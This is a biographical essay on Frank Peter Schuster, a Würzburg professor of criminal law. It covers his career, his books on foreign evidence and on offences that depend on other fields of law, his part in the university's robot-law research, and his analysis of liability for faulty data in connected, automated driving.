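# Frank Peter Schuster, professor of criminal law in Würzburg: career and path to the law of automated systems

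## Education, academic posts and the Würzburg chair

Frank Peter Schuster is a German professor of criminal law at the University of Würzburg. His chair covers cross-border criminal cases and economic criminal law, which deals with crimes committed in and through companies, including tax crime. If a self-driving car kills someone and there is no driver to blame, prosecutors have to ask whether an engineer or manager at the manufacturer committed a crime, which is partly a question of economic criminal law. Schuster has written on automated driving and works in the same faculty as Eric Hilgendorf, whose research on "robot law" includes the legal questions raised by robots, automated vehicles and AI.

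### How a German lawyer becomes a professor

German law students finish university with the first state examination. They then complete about two years of practical training in courts, public offices and law firms before taking the second state examination, which qualifies them to work as judges, prosecutors or attorneys. The University of Würzburg's *Curriculum vitae* of a professor specializing in company law, for example, lists this training at the district courts of Darmstadt and Frankfurt, with a stay in Lyon, between 1994 and 1996.

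Those who want an academic career also write a doctoral thesis, before or after the second examination, and then complete the Habilitation. This second qualification is usually based on another, larger book and brings a licence to teach named subjects. The criminal lawyer Christoph Safferling, for example, received that licence for criminal law and criminal procedure at Erlangen in June 2006, according to FAU's *Professor Dr. Christoph Safferling, LL.M. (LSE)*. The last step is a chair (*Lehrstuhl*), a full professorship with its own field, staff and budget.

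All this takes a long time. Stefanie Schmahl, for example, who holds a chair of public and international law at Würzburg, passed her first examination in 1993, completed her doctorate in 1996, passed her second examination in 1997 and completed her Habilitation in 2004, according to the university's *Curriculum Vitae* of her.

### From Mainz to Würzburg

The earliest firm date in Schuster's career is 2005, when the University of Mainz accepted his doctoral thesis. The Berlin publisher Duncker & Humblot published it a year later as a book of about 300 pages. *Verwertbarkeit im Ausland gewonnener Beweise im deutschen Strafprozess* (Schuster, 2006) deals with the use in German criminal trials of evidence gathered abroad.

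The University of Würzburg's *Tamina Preuß* page, the staff page of a researcher at the chair, lists Schuster's title "Mag. iur." (*Magister iuris*, a university law degree) without a year or awarding university. The chair's news, course lists and staff pages also give no dates for Schuster's law studies, state examinations or practical training, and list no post between Mainz and Würzburg. They don't date the Habilitation either, for which Schuster wrote a book on how criminal offences depend on rules from other fields of law. Since the Habilitation traditionally comes before a chair, it probably took place between 2005 and the move to Würzburg.

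The move can only be dated approximately. The University of Würzburg's archive of the chair's courses goes back to the summer semester of 2011, which in Germany begins in April. The chair's oldest news item, from 28 July 2011, concerns a revision course in criminal law, and others from that autumn cover practice examinations and the next semester's teaching. The chair was therefore active by mid-2011. This is good evidence of teaching but weaker evidence of an appointment, because German faculties often ask a candidate to stand in at a vacant chair for a semester or two before the formal appointment.

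Schuster was appointed to the Würzburg chair no later than the late spring of 2012. The University of Würzburg's *Einladung* (2012) gives the "Lehrstuhl für Internationales Strafrecht, Prof. Dr. Frank Schuster" as the address for replies, due by 15 June, to a joint faculty ceremony on 6 July. Professors Florian Bien, Ekkehard Hofmann and Schuster gave their inaugural lectures there, with Schuster speaking on European directives and the interpretation of criminal statutes. The unbroken run of courses and news makes 2011 the more likely year of his appointment.

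### What the chair covers

The chair's full German name is *Lehrstuhl für Internationales Strafrecht, Strafprozessrecht, Wirtschafts- und Steuerstrafrecht*. The University of Würzburg's *Chairs and Professorships* page lists it in English as the "Chair of International Criminal Law, Criminal Procedure Law, Economic and Tax Criminal Law". It is one of four chairs in the Institute of Criminal Law and Criminology.

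The German term for "international criminal law" is broader than the English one, which usually refers to war crimes and the tribunals that try them. The German term also covers the rules on which country may punish an offence, cross-border cooperation between police and courts, and the growing body of EU criminal law. Schuster's thesis on foreign evidence falls within these additional areas, as does most of the chair's international teaching, judging by the course titles.

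Some descriptions of Schuster give his field as "economic and internet criminal law". This looks like a mistake. The university does not use the phrase in the chair's German or English name, and no course title in the archive contains it. Other chairs cover the closest subjects, with information law and legal informatics at Hilgendorf's and media criminal law at Tobias Reinbacher's. The phrase could conceivably come from an earlier official name, since the 2012 invitation gives only the short form, but that form already includes "international". Perhaps someone read "int" as "internet" in an abbreviation like the one in the chair's e-mail address, which begins "l-intstraf". Or the phrase may loosely describe the chair's research, which includes a project on social media and criminal law funded by the DFG, Germany's main public funder of research.

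The course archive gives a better idea of the chair's daily work than its name does. Between summer 2012 and summer 2025 it contains course titles for 22 semesters, in which the main subjects came up this often:

| Course | Semesters | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Basic courses in criminal law (parts III to V) | 20 | The individual offences in the Criminal Code |
| European criminal law and comparative criminal law | 11 | EU influence on national criminal law; how other countries' systems differ |
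| Revision course on the "general part" | 10 | Rules common to all offences, such as intent, negligence, attempt and complicity |
| Economic criminal law | 9 | Offences in business life |
| Advanced exercises | 6 | Solving cases in writing |
| European and German cartel sanctions | 2 | Penalties for companies that fix prices or divide up markets |

Most of Schuster's teaching is standard for a German professor of criminal law, who has to prepare large numbers of students for the first state examination. His specialist courses cover European and economic law. No course is named specifically for tax crime, although it is in the chair's name, and no course title includes AI or automated vehicles. Evidence of his interest in automated systems has to come from his publications and research projects.

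In the summer of 2016, Schuster offered a seminar on current questions of economic criminal law with Nikolaus Bosch and Nina Nestler of the University of Bayreuth and two attorneys from Frankfurt and Mainz, as announced in the University of Würzburg's *Aktuelle Fragen des Wirtschaftsstrafrechts*. His chair also took students to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for criminal cases, in the winter of 2012/13 and to The Hague in 2017, according to the university's *Exkursionen* page.

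Between June 2017 and April 2020, the news headlines on the chair's pages at the University of Würzburg were mostly about lectures, examinations and conferences, including meetings of a Chinese-German association of criminal law teachers in Hangzhou and Würzburg. One headline concerned the new offence of illegal car racing. Only one mentioned AI, "Digitization, Artificial Intelligence and the Law", from December 2018.

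### The Schönke/Schröder commentary and the deanship

Schuster is also a contributor to *Schönke/Schröder*, a standard commentary on the German Criminal Code named after two earlier authors, Adolf Schönke and Horst Schröder. A legal commentary goes through a statute section by section. Its contributors explain what the words mean, collect the court decisions on them, set out where scholars disagree and usually take a side. German lawyers rely heavily on commentaries because the Code is brief. For example, it criminalizes causing death by negligence without defining negligence. Judges and attorneys consult commentaries on disputed points and often cite them.

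The 30th edition has 3,360 pages and the imprint "Munich 2019", although the chair's news item on its publication is dated 8 May 2018. The contributors divide the Code among themselves, and the headline of that item does not list which provisions Schuster covers. This matters for the law of automated systems because the sections on intent and negligence, unlike many others, bear directly on an accident with a self-driving car.

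Schuster's best-documented office in the faculty is dean of studies (*Studiendekan*), the professor responsible for the organisation and quality of teaching. The dean, who leads the whole faculty, holds a separate office. According to the University of Würzburg, Schuster's colleagues elected him dean of studies for a three-year term from 1 October 2022 to the end of September 2025.

It is uncertain whether Schuster was still dean of studies in March 2026. The faculty announced in the University of Würzburg's *News-Archiv* that he would present the Würzburg law degree to prospective students at an information day on 4 March. Either a current or a former dean of studies would be an obvious choice for that talk, and the announcement lists him simply as a professor.

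## Two books on foreign evidence and on criminal law's dependence on other law

Schuster's doctoral thesis and Habilitation book both concern criminal courts that have to work with rules from outside German criminal law. The thesis deals with the rules of other countries whose police or judges have gathered evidence that a German prosecutor wants to use, and the Habilitation book deals with rules from other fields of law, such as tax law. The thesis is easier to trace through the later debate because the Federal Court of Justice (*Bundesgerichtshof*, BGH) has cited it on several points, mostly in agreement.

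### How foreign evidence reaches a German court

A German prosecutor who wants to question a suspect in Switzerland has no authority there, so German officials ask the Swiss authorities for help, a procedure known as mutual legal assistance. Swiss officials question the suspect, usually under their own rules, and send the record to Germany. A German court must then decide which country's rules count and whether anyone broke them. If so, it must also decide whether to exclude the record, because German law does not exclude evidence after every breach.

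When a prosecutor presents evidence, the court normally assumes that the authorities obtained it in the prescribed way. Gleß (2013), in *Grenzüberschreitende Beweissammlung*, calls this the "legal connotation" of evidence. A record made under foreign rules may have the wrong connotation for a German trial even if the foreign officials followed their own law. As of 2013, Germany, Austria and Switzerland had no general statutory rule for this situation. Courts decided case by case, sometimes favouring the law of the place where officials gathered the evidence (*lex loci*) and sometimes the law of the trial court (*lex fori*).

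A case from the Swiss canton of Lucerne, which the BGH decided in 1994, shows why the choice matters. A Lucerne official had questioned a suspect without first explaining the right to remain silent. German officials have to give that warning, and German courts generally exclude a confession made without it. The statement was therefore unusable if German rules applied in full, but usable if only Lucerne's rules counted and the official had followed them. The BGH allowed it because the questioning had met the basic requirements of the rule of law. Gleß reports that this approach drew increasing criticism as suspects gained stronger rights.

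In 2008, by contrast, a Zurich court excluded records of witness interviews because Hungarian authorities, applying a law protecting victims, had kept the defence lawyers out. The court relied mainly on the accused's right under the European Convention on Human Rights to confront witnesses.

### Schuster's position

Schuster's thesis, volume 198 in a series on procedural law, came out when German courts had not settled any of these questions. The passages that later courts and scholars cite show its position on the main points.

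Schuster treats the use of foreign evidence in a German trial as a question of German law, so a foreign official's compliance with local rules does not settle whether the evidence can be used. At least for phone taps, though, Schuster is among the scholars who want German courts to check whether the foreign order was lawful under the foreign country's own rules. Whatever either country's procedural rules allow, German courts should exclude evidence that the authorities obtained in breach of binding human-rights guarantees, such as the ban on torture, or of basic principles of the rule of law, which lawyers call *ordre public*.

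Schuster also looks at whether the state that gathered the evidence acted wrongfully. Gleß mentions this part of the thesis when discussing a murder case the BGH decided in 2010. A prosecution witness had given evidence in Turkey with neither the accused nor a defence lawyer present. The BGH upheld the conviction. The trial court had treated the statement with particular caution and had other evidence, and the German authorities had tried hard to arrange for the defence to question the witness. In the BGH's view, the German justice system was not at fault for their failure to do so.

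Gleß objects that if the accused had no chance to question a witness, it makes no difference to them which government is to blame. This seems correct for the right of confrontation, whose purpose is to let the defence test what a witness says. Focusing on the state that gathered the evidence can also let the state that uses it off too lightly. In *Stojkovic* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights held France responsible after French officials had attended the questioning in Belgium of a suspect who had no lawyer present, and France had then used the record.

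### The Czech phone taps

The most detailed response to the thesis came in BGH (2012), a smuggling case in which three Czech nationals appealed against prison sentences of several years. They had organised two shipments of untaxed Chinese cigarettes out of the Hamburg free port, in November 2007 and March 2008, evading about €2.75 million in customs duties and taxes. The evidence against them was largely phone calls that Czech investigators had recorded under orders from two Prague courts. The recordings were made for a Czech investigation, without any request from Germany. The Hamburg prosecutors asked for them in May 2009 and eventually received recordings of about 45,000 calls.

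The defence raised three objections. First, a treaty between the two countries required a German court to confirm that German law would have allowed the taps, and nobody had obtained that confirmation. Second, Germany had not added gang smuggling to its list of offences that justify phone tapping until January 2008, after one of the Prague orders. Third, the Prague judges had not given enough reasons for their orders under either Czech or German standards.

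The BGH held that the treaty allowed the Czech authorities to refuse the request because the confirmation was missing, but did not oblige them to. The court cited Schuster's thesis for the point that a state may help another even when it has no duty to. It added that the conditions for a German judge to give the confirmation had existed in May 2009, so the Hamburg prosecutors could have obtained the recordings lawfully. It rejected the second objection by applying the law in force at the time of the request, since new procedural rules also apply to pending cases.

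The court disagreed with Schuster on the third objection. It rejected the view that German judges must check a foreign tapping order against foreign law. For that view it quoted the criminal lawyer Walter Perron, with a "see also" reference to Schuster's thesis and a 2006 article. The court reasoned that if a German court declared a Czech order unlawful under Czech law when no Czech court had overturned it, it would be claiming a power it did not have and undermining the mutual trust on which judicial cooperation in the European Union depends. The court kept the minimum standard of human rights and *ordre public*, again citing Schuster, and found that the Prague orders met it.

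The ruling had some precedent. In October 2005, the same year Mainz accepted the thesis, BGH (2005) had already held in another case involving Czech phone taps that a breach of foreign formal requirements could not lead to evidence being excluded in Germany. The 2012 decision applies at least where the foreign state was already running its own investigation. The court left open what would happen if German authorities sent a request abroad to get around stricter German rules.

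The BGH's position has a good practical argument behind it, since German judges might otherwise need expert opinions on Czech constitutional law before they could play a recording in court. But it means that people lose protection because of where the tap took place. If the police tap a phone in Germany and the defence objects, the trial court has to review fully whether the conditions for the order were met. The BGH accepted that its standard for foreign taps was not quite the same. The defendants also could not count on a Czech trial to test the orders, because the Czech authorities had dropped their own case to the extent that they could not show any import of untaxed cigarettes into Czech territory. Schuster's additional check would have closed this gap but caused some friction between courts.

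Gleß reads the 2012 decision more favourably, as a move towards putting individual rights at the centre. This reading fits the court's language better than its result. The court wrote that international law now recognises individuals as holders of rights, but it still let the prosecution use every recording.

The dispute has since moved from phone calls to encrypted messaging services. Under the BGH's *ANOM-Chatdaten zur Aufklärung schwerer Straftaten verwertbar* (2025), German courts may use ANOM chats, which US authorities supplied, to solve serious crimes. The defendant in that case had received seven and a half years for 35 counts of drug dealing.

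### Offences that depend on other law

Schuster's second book is probably *Das Verhältnis von Strafnormen und Bezugsnormen aus anderen Rechtsgebieten* ("The relationship between criminal norms and reference norms from other fields of law", 2012). Mainz is a reasonable guess for the university that accepted it as a Habilitation.

A reference norm is a rule from outside criminal law on which an offence depends. For example, theft consists of taking something that belongs to someone else, and property law determines who owns it. Lawyers call "belonging to someone else" a normative element of the offence because it describes a legal relationship.

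Other offences depend more heavily on outside law. A blanket statute (*Blankettgesetz*) sets a penalty but leaves the description of the forbidden conduct to another law. German legislation, EU rules or even decisions of public authorities can supply that description, according to TU Dresden's teaching sheet *Blankettgesetze und normative Tatbestandsmerkmale*.

Cornelius (2016), in *Verweisungsbedingte Akzessorietät bei Straftatbeständen*, uses EU sanctions against terrorist groups as an example of this. The UN Security Council passes a resolution, and the EU turns it into a regulation that prohibits dealings with certain people and organisations. German foreign trade law then makes it a crime to breach the current version of the regulation. This way, Parliament avoids repeating long lists of rules and can keep up with EU and UN decisions.

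The drawback is a loss of legal certainty. Under Article 103 of the German constitution, the state may punish an act only if a law had made it a crime beforehand. An exporter who reads only the German statute won't learn which organisations are off limits. A "dynamic" reference, which always points to the latest version of the other rule, also allows officials outside the German parliament to change what counts as a crime. Cornelius proposes that the demands on parliament vary with the democratic legitimacy of the body that writes the other rule. He would also take into account that information technology has changed how people can find the law.

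Schuster was teaching these questions in the same year. *Vorlesung Wirtschaftsstrafrecht* (Schuster, 2012), the outline of a lecture course on economic criminal law, begins its general part with blanket statutes and normative elements. It covers "reading in" (*Hineinlesen*), in which a lawyer treats the text of the reference norm as if it were part of the criminal statute. The topics that follow include legal certainty, mistakes, changes in the law and the use of interpretations from other fields. The outline does not give Schuster's answers on these topics.

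Changes in the law cause problems because German criminal law gives defendants the benefit of a more lenient law passed after the act but before the judgment. Suppose a company sells goods to an organisation on a sanctions list, and the EU removes the organisation from the list a year later. If "reading in" makes the list part of the criminal law, the company's managers could argue that the law has become more lenient. But a court can still apply a temporary law to acts committed while it was in force, so the result may depend on whether the court regards the sanctions as temporary. In the cigarette smugglers' case, the later law was harsher, but it concerned procedure, where the rule on leniency does not apply.

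A civil court can extend a rule to similar cases that the rule's wording does not cover, but a criminal court may not do so to a defendant's disadvantage. A criminal judge who simply adopts a civil court's reading of a reference norm may therefore punish someone for conduct that no statute clearly prohibits.

### The taxpayer who does not know that tax is owed

Mistakes are probably the hardest part of the subject, and Cornelius leaves them out. For example, a nurse might sell some bitcoin after six months for a profit of €20,000 and not declare it. The nurse knows what happened but sincerely believes that private sales of this kind are tax-free. German law taxes such a profit if the seller has held the bitcoin for a year or less.

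The German Criminal Code has two rules on mistakes, and they lead to very different results in the nurse's case. Under section 16, people who are unaware of a circumstance that forms part of the offence act without intent. Tax evasion requires intent, so the nurse would not be guilty of it, although gross carelessness could still lead to a fine for a non-criminal offence. Section 17 covers people who know what they are doing but not that it is wrong. They escape punishment only if they could not have avoided the mistake. The nurse could have looked up the rule or asked a tax adviser, so a conviction would be likely, perhaps with a lower sentence.

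A taxpayer who mixes up receipts or forgets a fee for an article has clearly made a mistake of fact and lacks intent. For harder cases like the nurse's, German courts and most scholars have long followed the "tax-claim theory", according to Kuhlen (2018), in *租税刑法における故意と錯誤*, the Japanese translation of a German essay from 2015. Tax evasion means causing the state to receive less tax than it is owed, so on this theory the state's claim to the tax is part of the offence, and someone who doesn't know about the claim has no intent to evade it.

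Opponents can reply that tax evasion is a blanket offence. Once a lawyer reads the tax rules into it, the nurse has misunderstood what the law requires, and section 17 covers that mistake. Ignorance of the law does not normally protect people, and it seems odd to make an exception for those who never bother to learn about their taxes.

The best answer to this draws on the comparison with theft. Suppose someone buys a bicycle and takes it from the seller's yard, believing that signing the contract had made them its owner. Under German law, ownership normally passes only when the seller hands the bicycle over. The buyer has misunderstood property law but does not intend to take another person's property. Ownership exists only because of legal rules, yet people encounter it as a fact about the world, and a tax debt is much the same. The theory also protects careless taxpayers less than it seems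 to, because someone who thinks that tax may well be due and accepts that risk has intent.

The tax-claim theory has an awkward consequence when someone wrongly believes that tax is due. Suppose the nurse had held the bitcoin for two years, so that no tax was due, but believed that it was and hid the profit. If a tax debt counts as a fact, the nurse has tried to evade a tax that did not exist, and German law can punish an attempt that was bound to fail. If the mistake is only about the law, the nurse has committed an imaginary crime, which is not punishable. Schuster's outline pairs this distinction with the one between sections 16 and 17 but does not show his position on either.

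### European directives and technical rules

Schuster addressed a related problem in his inaugural lecture on European directives and criminal statutes. A directive sets a goal that each EU country must achieve through its own laws, and national courts must interpret those laws in line with the directive as far as they can.

In criminal law, this duty is subject to the same constitutional limit as blanket statutes. For example, a German statute might punish the illegal dumping of waste, and a new directive might define waste more broadly than German courts have. The courts can adopt the broader meaning only if the German statute's wording allows it, because a directive alone cannot make anyone criminally liable. The University of Würzburg's invitation gives only the lecture's title, without indicating where Schuster would set this limit.

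Schuster's 2012 outline deals with criminal product liability separately from the theory of reference norms, under a heading on how to attribute responsibility within a company. The topics there are proof of causation, board decisions, the division of labour and the duty to prevent harm. The outline does not extend the theory to technical safety rules, such as standards for brakes or software. The two subjects also differ in law, because the offence of causing death by negligence does not refer to any technical standard. A court that consults one is using it to judge how careful a manufacturer should have been.

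## Links to Würzburg's robot-law research

Schuster's first documented work on automated vehicles was a talk in December 2015 at a conference of Eric Hilgendorf's research centre on robot law. Schuster has since written three chapters for two books in the centre's series, but he does not appear on its staff list, so he is better described as a faculty colleague and contributor than as a member. Hilgendorf was dean when Schuster gave his inaugural lecture in 2012, but this shows only that they worked in the same faculty.

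### Hilgendorf's research centre

Hilgendorf has doctorates in philosophy and law and came to Würzburg in 2001 from a professorship in Konstanz, according to the University of Würzburg's *Leiter der Forschungsstelle*. Long before he worked on robots, he wrote his legal thesis on criminal product liability, the punishment of individuals in a company for injuries or deaths that its products cause.

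Hilgendorf founded the centre at his chair in mid-2010 under the name "RobotRecht". It studies driverless vehicles, robots that work alongside people in factories and homes, and AI software, according to the University of Würzburg's *The research centre about itself*. At the beginning of 2025 it became the "Research Centre for AI and Robot Law".

Beck, Kusche and Valerius (2020) give the fullest history of the centre in *Digitalisierung, Automatisierung, KI und Recht*, a book for its tenth anniversary. The centre usually consists of about ten doctoral students working under Hilgendorf. It grew out of a project on robotics and legal responsibility, which the DFG funded from 2010 to 2016 after Hilgendorf and the Würzburg computer scientist Klaus Schilling applied together. At first the researchers dealt mainly with licensing and liability, for example whether a high-tech wheelchair could get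 official approval. They soon took up automated driving as well, in a project with Audi in 2013 and an EU project with Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler in 2014. The editors call the centre the first of its kind in Germany at the time. They are hardly neutral, since Susanne Beck edits the centre's book series with Hilgendorf and Carsten Kusche appears on its team page, but the early date makes the claim plausible.

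Many of the questions come from everyday life. Land der Ideen's *RobotRecht research centre*, a short profile published when the centre won an award in 2015, gives the example of a smart refrigerator that orders 3,000 quarts of soft drinks. In Hilgendorf's *Autonome Systeme und neue Mobilität* (2017), the criminal lawyer Brian Valerius recalls relying on his car's distance warning while rolling backwards out of a parking space in neutral. He noticed rather late that it beeps only in reverse gear. Drivers who trust a system that isn't active can still be responsible for what happens.

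The book series *Robotik und Recht* ("Robotics and Law") contains conference volumes and many doctoral theses. Hilgendorf's 2017 book is number 11 and the anniversary book is number 20.

### A project on cloud computing

The earliest link between Schuster and the centre's work was a project on the law of secure cloud computing rather than robots. The centre lists this project, SCC-Jur, among its own. Companies were renting storage and computing power over the internet, but much of the law on data protection, civil liability and crime in the cloud was unclear. The project was meant to identify the legal problems and work out solutions, according to the University of Würzburg's *Accompanying Research Secure Cloud Computing* (2014).

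Müller (2020) thanks Schuster, who supervised the doctoral thesis *Cloud Computing*, for suggesting its topic and for making it possible to work on the SCC-Jur project. This suggests that Schuster had at least some say in staffing the project and perhaps ran part of it. Hilgendorf was the thesis's second examiner.

The thesis is about insiders, such as a cloud provider's employee who copies customers' files. Spying on data is a crime in German law only if the data have special protection against unauthorised access and the offender overcomes it. An administrator who has the necessary access may not have to overcome any protection. Müller examines which insider attacks the offence covers and which go unpunished, and looks for protection in other statutes.

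The project's dates and funder are unclear. Müller gives the funding period as April 2015 to April 2018, but the centre's notice has a date in May 2014. Müller names the economics ministry as the funder, while Schuster names the research ministry in his 2015 conference slides. Schuster is probably right, because the funding programme Müller mentions, "IKT 2020", belonged to the research ministry.

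### The technology law conferences

The centre's first recorded conference was a meeting on robotics and legislation in Bielefeld in May 2012, according to the University of Würzburg. Schuster spoke at the third conference in its later series on technology law, "On the way to the autonomous vehicle", held in Würzburg on 11 and 12 December 2015. The programme in the university's *3rd Würzburg Conference on Technology Law* lists him directly after Hilgendorf's opening lecture. The other speakers came from five other universities and the insurer Munich Re, so speakers did not have to belong to the centre.

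Schuster's subject was provider liability, the responsibility of those who transmit or store other people's data for what that data contains or causes. His slides, *Providerhaftung und der Straßenverkehr der Zukunft* (2015), list cloud technology as an element of connected driving, with "SCC-Jur" in brackets next to it. This is the clearest evidence from Schuster himself of a link between the cloud project and his work on cars.

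At the fourth conference, held in Munich on 30 and 31 May 2016, Schuster spoke about the "dilemma problem", which is how a car should react when every possible manoeuvre would injure or kill someone. His slides are titled *Das Dilemma-Problem aus Sicht der Automobilhersteller* ("The dilemma problem from the car manufacturers' point of view") (Schuster, 2016).

Both talks became chapters in Hilgendorf's 2017 book, the second as a reply to the criminal lawyer Jan Joerden. Schuster wrote two of the book's eight chapters, and the other six authors wrote one each. That makes him a substantial contributor to the centre's early work on automated driving. In the preface, Hilgendorf lists him among the authors and thanks the centre's staff separately.

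### The Chinese-German meetings

Hilgendorf founded the Chinese-German association of criminal law teachers with Genlin Liang of Peking University. Schuster's chair posted news of the association's meeting in Hangzhou in September 2017 and of its fifth meeting, in Würzburg, in August 2019. The headlines on the University of Würzburg site do not mention AI or show whether Schuster gave a talk.

These meetings are therefore weak evidence of any work on automated systems. They show that Schuster's chair took an interest in Hilgendorf's international work, which is unsurprising for a chair of international criminal law that regularly teaches comparative law.

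### MA-Netze-DiReKT

In May 2018, Schuster's chair announced that a research project on digitalisation and law was starting in the faculty. The project, called MA-Netze-DiReKT, consisted of events at which lawyers explained the law to small and medium-sized companies. Its name is short for a German title that begins with "multi-agent networks", although computer scientists use "multi-agent" for systems in which several programs interact. The European Social Fund, the EU's main fund for jobs and training, paid for the project.

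The plan, as set out in the leaflet University of Würzburg's *ESF MA-Netze-DiReKT*, was to build six networks of companies:

- contract and commercial law
- company law
- administrative and environmental law
- multimedia and competition law
- intellectual property
- criminal law, tort and product liability

Each network was to hold five events a year, such as workshops and seminars. Companies signed a cooperation agreement but paid nothing and took on no obligations. The project offered no legal advice on individual cases.

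According to the University of Würzburg's *ESF MA-Netze DiReKT* (2018), Hilgendorf's centre "essentially carries" the project, through a competence centre for digitalisation and law. The contact person worked at a different chair, for civil and commercial law, so it was not Hilgendorf's project alone. Beck and colleagues count it among the centre's work on ethical rules for AI, which seems questionable because the project's six networks were all about law.

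Schuster's role in the project is unclear. The two-sentence notice from his chair, the University of Würzburg's *EU-Projekt MA-Netze-DiReKT* (2018), mentions no role for him. A criminal lawyer would have fitted well into the sixth network, and an information sheet from November 2019, the University of Würzburg's *Strafrechtliche Produktverantwortung für Softwarefehler bei autonomen Systemen* (2019), deals with exactly his subject, the criminal liability of manufacturers for software faults. But the sheet has no named author. Its reading list contains two works by Schuster and three by Hilgendorf, so it could have come from either chair or from someone else in the project.

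One of the two works by Schuster on the same reading list is a passage from the *Schönke/Schröder* commentary about section 15 of the Criminal Code, which covers intent and negligence. He had therefore written on negligence in one of the standard commentaries by the time the faculty was explaining software faults to local companies.

### The AI headline of December 2018

Between 2017 and 2020, the chair's news included only one headline about AI, "Digitization, Artificial Intelligence and the Law". It almost certainly announced a conference, because Hilgendorf's chair held an international meeting with nearly the same title in the Würzburg Residence three months later, on 14 and 15 March 2019.

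The first day of the event was about AI, law and ethics, and the second was about the internet. Christoph Peylo, the head of Bosch's AI centre, gave the keynote lecture, and the organisers expected scholars from Brazil, Turkey, India, Italy, Taiwan, Israel and China. The University of Würzburg's announcement, *Digitisation, AI and the Law*, does not mention Schuster. His chair was probably just advertising a colleague's event, and the headline is weak evidence about his own research.

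The 2020 anniversary book is much better evidence. It contains a chapter by Schuster, about 15 pages long, on AI, automation and criminal responsibility. Its title is broader than those of his earlier chapters, which were about road traffic. Beck and colleagues placed the chapter in the part on general rules of criminal law, next to chapters on robots and self-defence and on AI in hospitals.

### Social media and criminal law

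The DFG project on social media and criminal law belongs to Schuster's own chair. The chair's site map at the University of Würzburg lists only the project's title, which could cover anything from insults and threats to fraud with fake profiles. Still, a funded project at the chair shows a commitment to internet law that doesn't depend on invitations from Hilgendorf.

This circle shared an interest in internet crime. Hilgendorf names computer and internet criminal law among his main fields. In the anniversary book, others wrote chapters on social bots, fake news, online defamation and cyberbullying, while Schuster wrote about AI.

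### Activity in 2025 and 2026

The centre has continued to work on AI under its new name. One of Hilgendorf's doctoral students, Johannes Härtlein, is writing a thesis on how to regulate generative AI, and Baran Kizilirmak has completed one on criminal liability for offences involving autonomous AI systems. According to the University of Würzburg's *AI & Digitalisation*, the centre also supports the faculty's Legal Tech Centre, which took part with Hilgendorf's chair in a Munich conference on the impact of AI in September 2025.

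Schuster's documented activity in these years is mostly teaching. In summer 2025 his chair offered a basic course in criminal law and two courses on European criminal law, and its University of Würzburg web pages also have an entry for summer 2026 courses. The 2020 anniversary chapter is his latest documented contribution to the robot-law centre. He may well have continued working on automated systems elsewhere, since German law professors publish mainly in journals and commentaries.

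### From the cloud to the car

There is no record of Schuster explaining why he took up automated driving. The order of events suggests that he came to it through internet law. Funding for SCC-Jur began in April 2015, and eight months later he was applying the law on internet providers to road traffic. A connected car constantly exchanges data with other vehicles and servers, so a lawyer who already worked on liability in the cloud had something to contribute. He turned only in the following year to the choice between possible victims, a problem that would exist even if cars had no internet connection.

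Hilgendorf's conferences clearly provided the occasion, but it is harder to tell how much they shaped Schuster's interests. He may have been looking for a place to present ideas from the cloud project, or Hilgendorf may have asked him for a talk and he chose the angle he knew best. Either way, he started from a different topic than Hilgendorf, who had begun with the criminal liability of manufacturers. By 2019 Schuster was writing about that too, in an article on manufacturers and automated driving.

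## Schuster's writing on connected and automated driving

Schuster has two chapters in Hilgendorf's 2017 volume. In the chapter on internet providers, he argues that companies supplying data to self-driving cars should be liable for that data under civil and criminal law. In the chapter on unavoidable collisions, he looks for ways to spare car developers a manslaughter charge.

### Who answers for bad data

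In Germany, 3,459 people died on the roads in 2015, compared with 589 victims of murder and manslaughter. Schuster expects automation to reduce road deaths, but a car's own radar and cameras can detect things only 200 or 300 metres ahead and not around bends. Cars that exchange data can warn each other of a traffic jam several kilometres away. Schuster assumes they would do this through a shared database, which he calls a "traffic cloud", but its maps may be out of date and its warnings may be false.

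Internet law protects companies that merely handle other people's data. When Schuster wrote, the rules were in the German Telemedia Act of 2007, which implemented an EU directive from 2000. They only limited the liability that a provider would otherwise have under any field of law, including criminal law, and they gave less protection the more the provider was involved with the content.

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to all providers since February 2024. A new German statute, the *Digitale-Dienste-Gesetz*, replaced the Telemedia Act that May. The basic scheme has hardly changed:

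| Activity | Telemedia Act | Digital Services Act | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering one's own content | Section 7 | No exemption | Ordinary liability |
| Transmitting data or giving access | Section 8 | Article 4 | Not liable for the content |
| Storing data briefly to speed up transmission | Section 9 | Article 5 | Not liable, under conditions |
| Storing data for users | Section 10 | Article 6 | Not liable until the provider knows of illegal content |
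| Monitoring others' data in general | Section 7 | Article 8 | No duty |

Lawmakers designed the provider liability rules for problems such as insults and pirated music, where mistakes are not normally fatal. Kian, an official at the economics ministry, asked in the talk *Ist die Providerhaftung im Lichte vernetzter autonomer Systeme noch zeitgemäß?* whether the rules still suited connected autonomous systems. Schuster's chapter takes up this doubt, which speakers had raised at the Würzburg technology law conference in October 2014.

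Schuster argues that no new rules are needed for the operator of a traffic cloud, because it can't use the exemptions from liability anyway. Much of its data comes from others, such as map companies and the cars themselves. But the operator processes this data and merges it into a single picture, and users can no longer tell who supplied what. In Schuster's view, the operator has then made the data its own and is liable for it like any author.

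Scholars disagree on whether a provider can "adopt" content in this way, and German courts have refused to assume adoption for rating portals, forum posts and auction sites. Schuster replies that the critics would reach the same result by asking who selects and controls the information. The Digital Services Act supports this, since its recitals deny the exemptions to providers whose active role gives them knowledge or control of the content. The argument is weaker for a service that passes a warning from one car to another unchanged, because such a service looks much more like a phone network.

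### A false hazard warning

In an invented case, a car on the motorway wrongly reports a broken-down lorry in the left lane. The mobile network carries the report to a traffic cloud, which sends a warning to nearby cars. One of them, driving itself at 130 km/h, brakes hard. A motorcyclist behind it can't stop in time and dies.

Prosecutors would consider causing death by negligence and dangerous interference with road traffic, which people can also commit negligently. Endangering a person or valuable property is enough for the second offence, and Schuster puts the usual threshold for property at only €750. The offence was rare when he wrote, accounting for 1,067 of the 179,002 defendants judged for traffic crimes in 2014. He thought connected driving could make it far more important.

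The sender's car made the report automatically, so its owner did nothing wrong at that moment. The owner could still be negligent for using the car despite knowing that a sensor was broken. In the same volume, edited by Hilgendorf, Valerius gives defective sensors as an example of a fault for which a vehicle's keeper may be responsible. The owner is not punishable if there was no sign of a fault.

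But if a hacker had faked the report to cause a crash, the interference alone would carry one to ten years in prison, and a murder conviction would mean a life sentence. Schuster saw no gap in the criminal law here, but the attackers are hard to find because they can operate from anywhere in the world.

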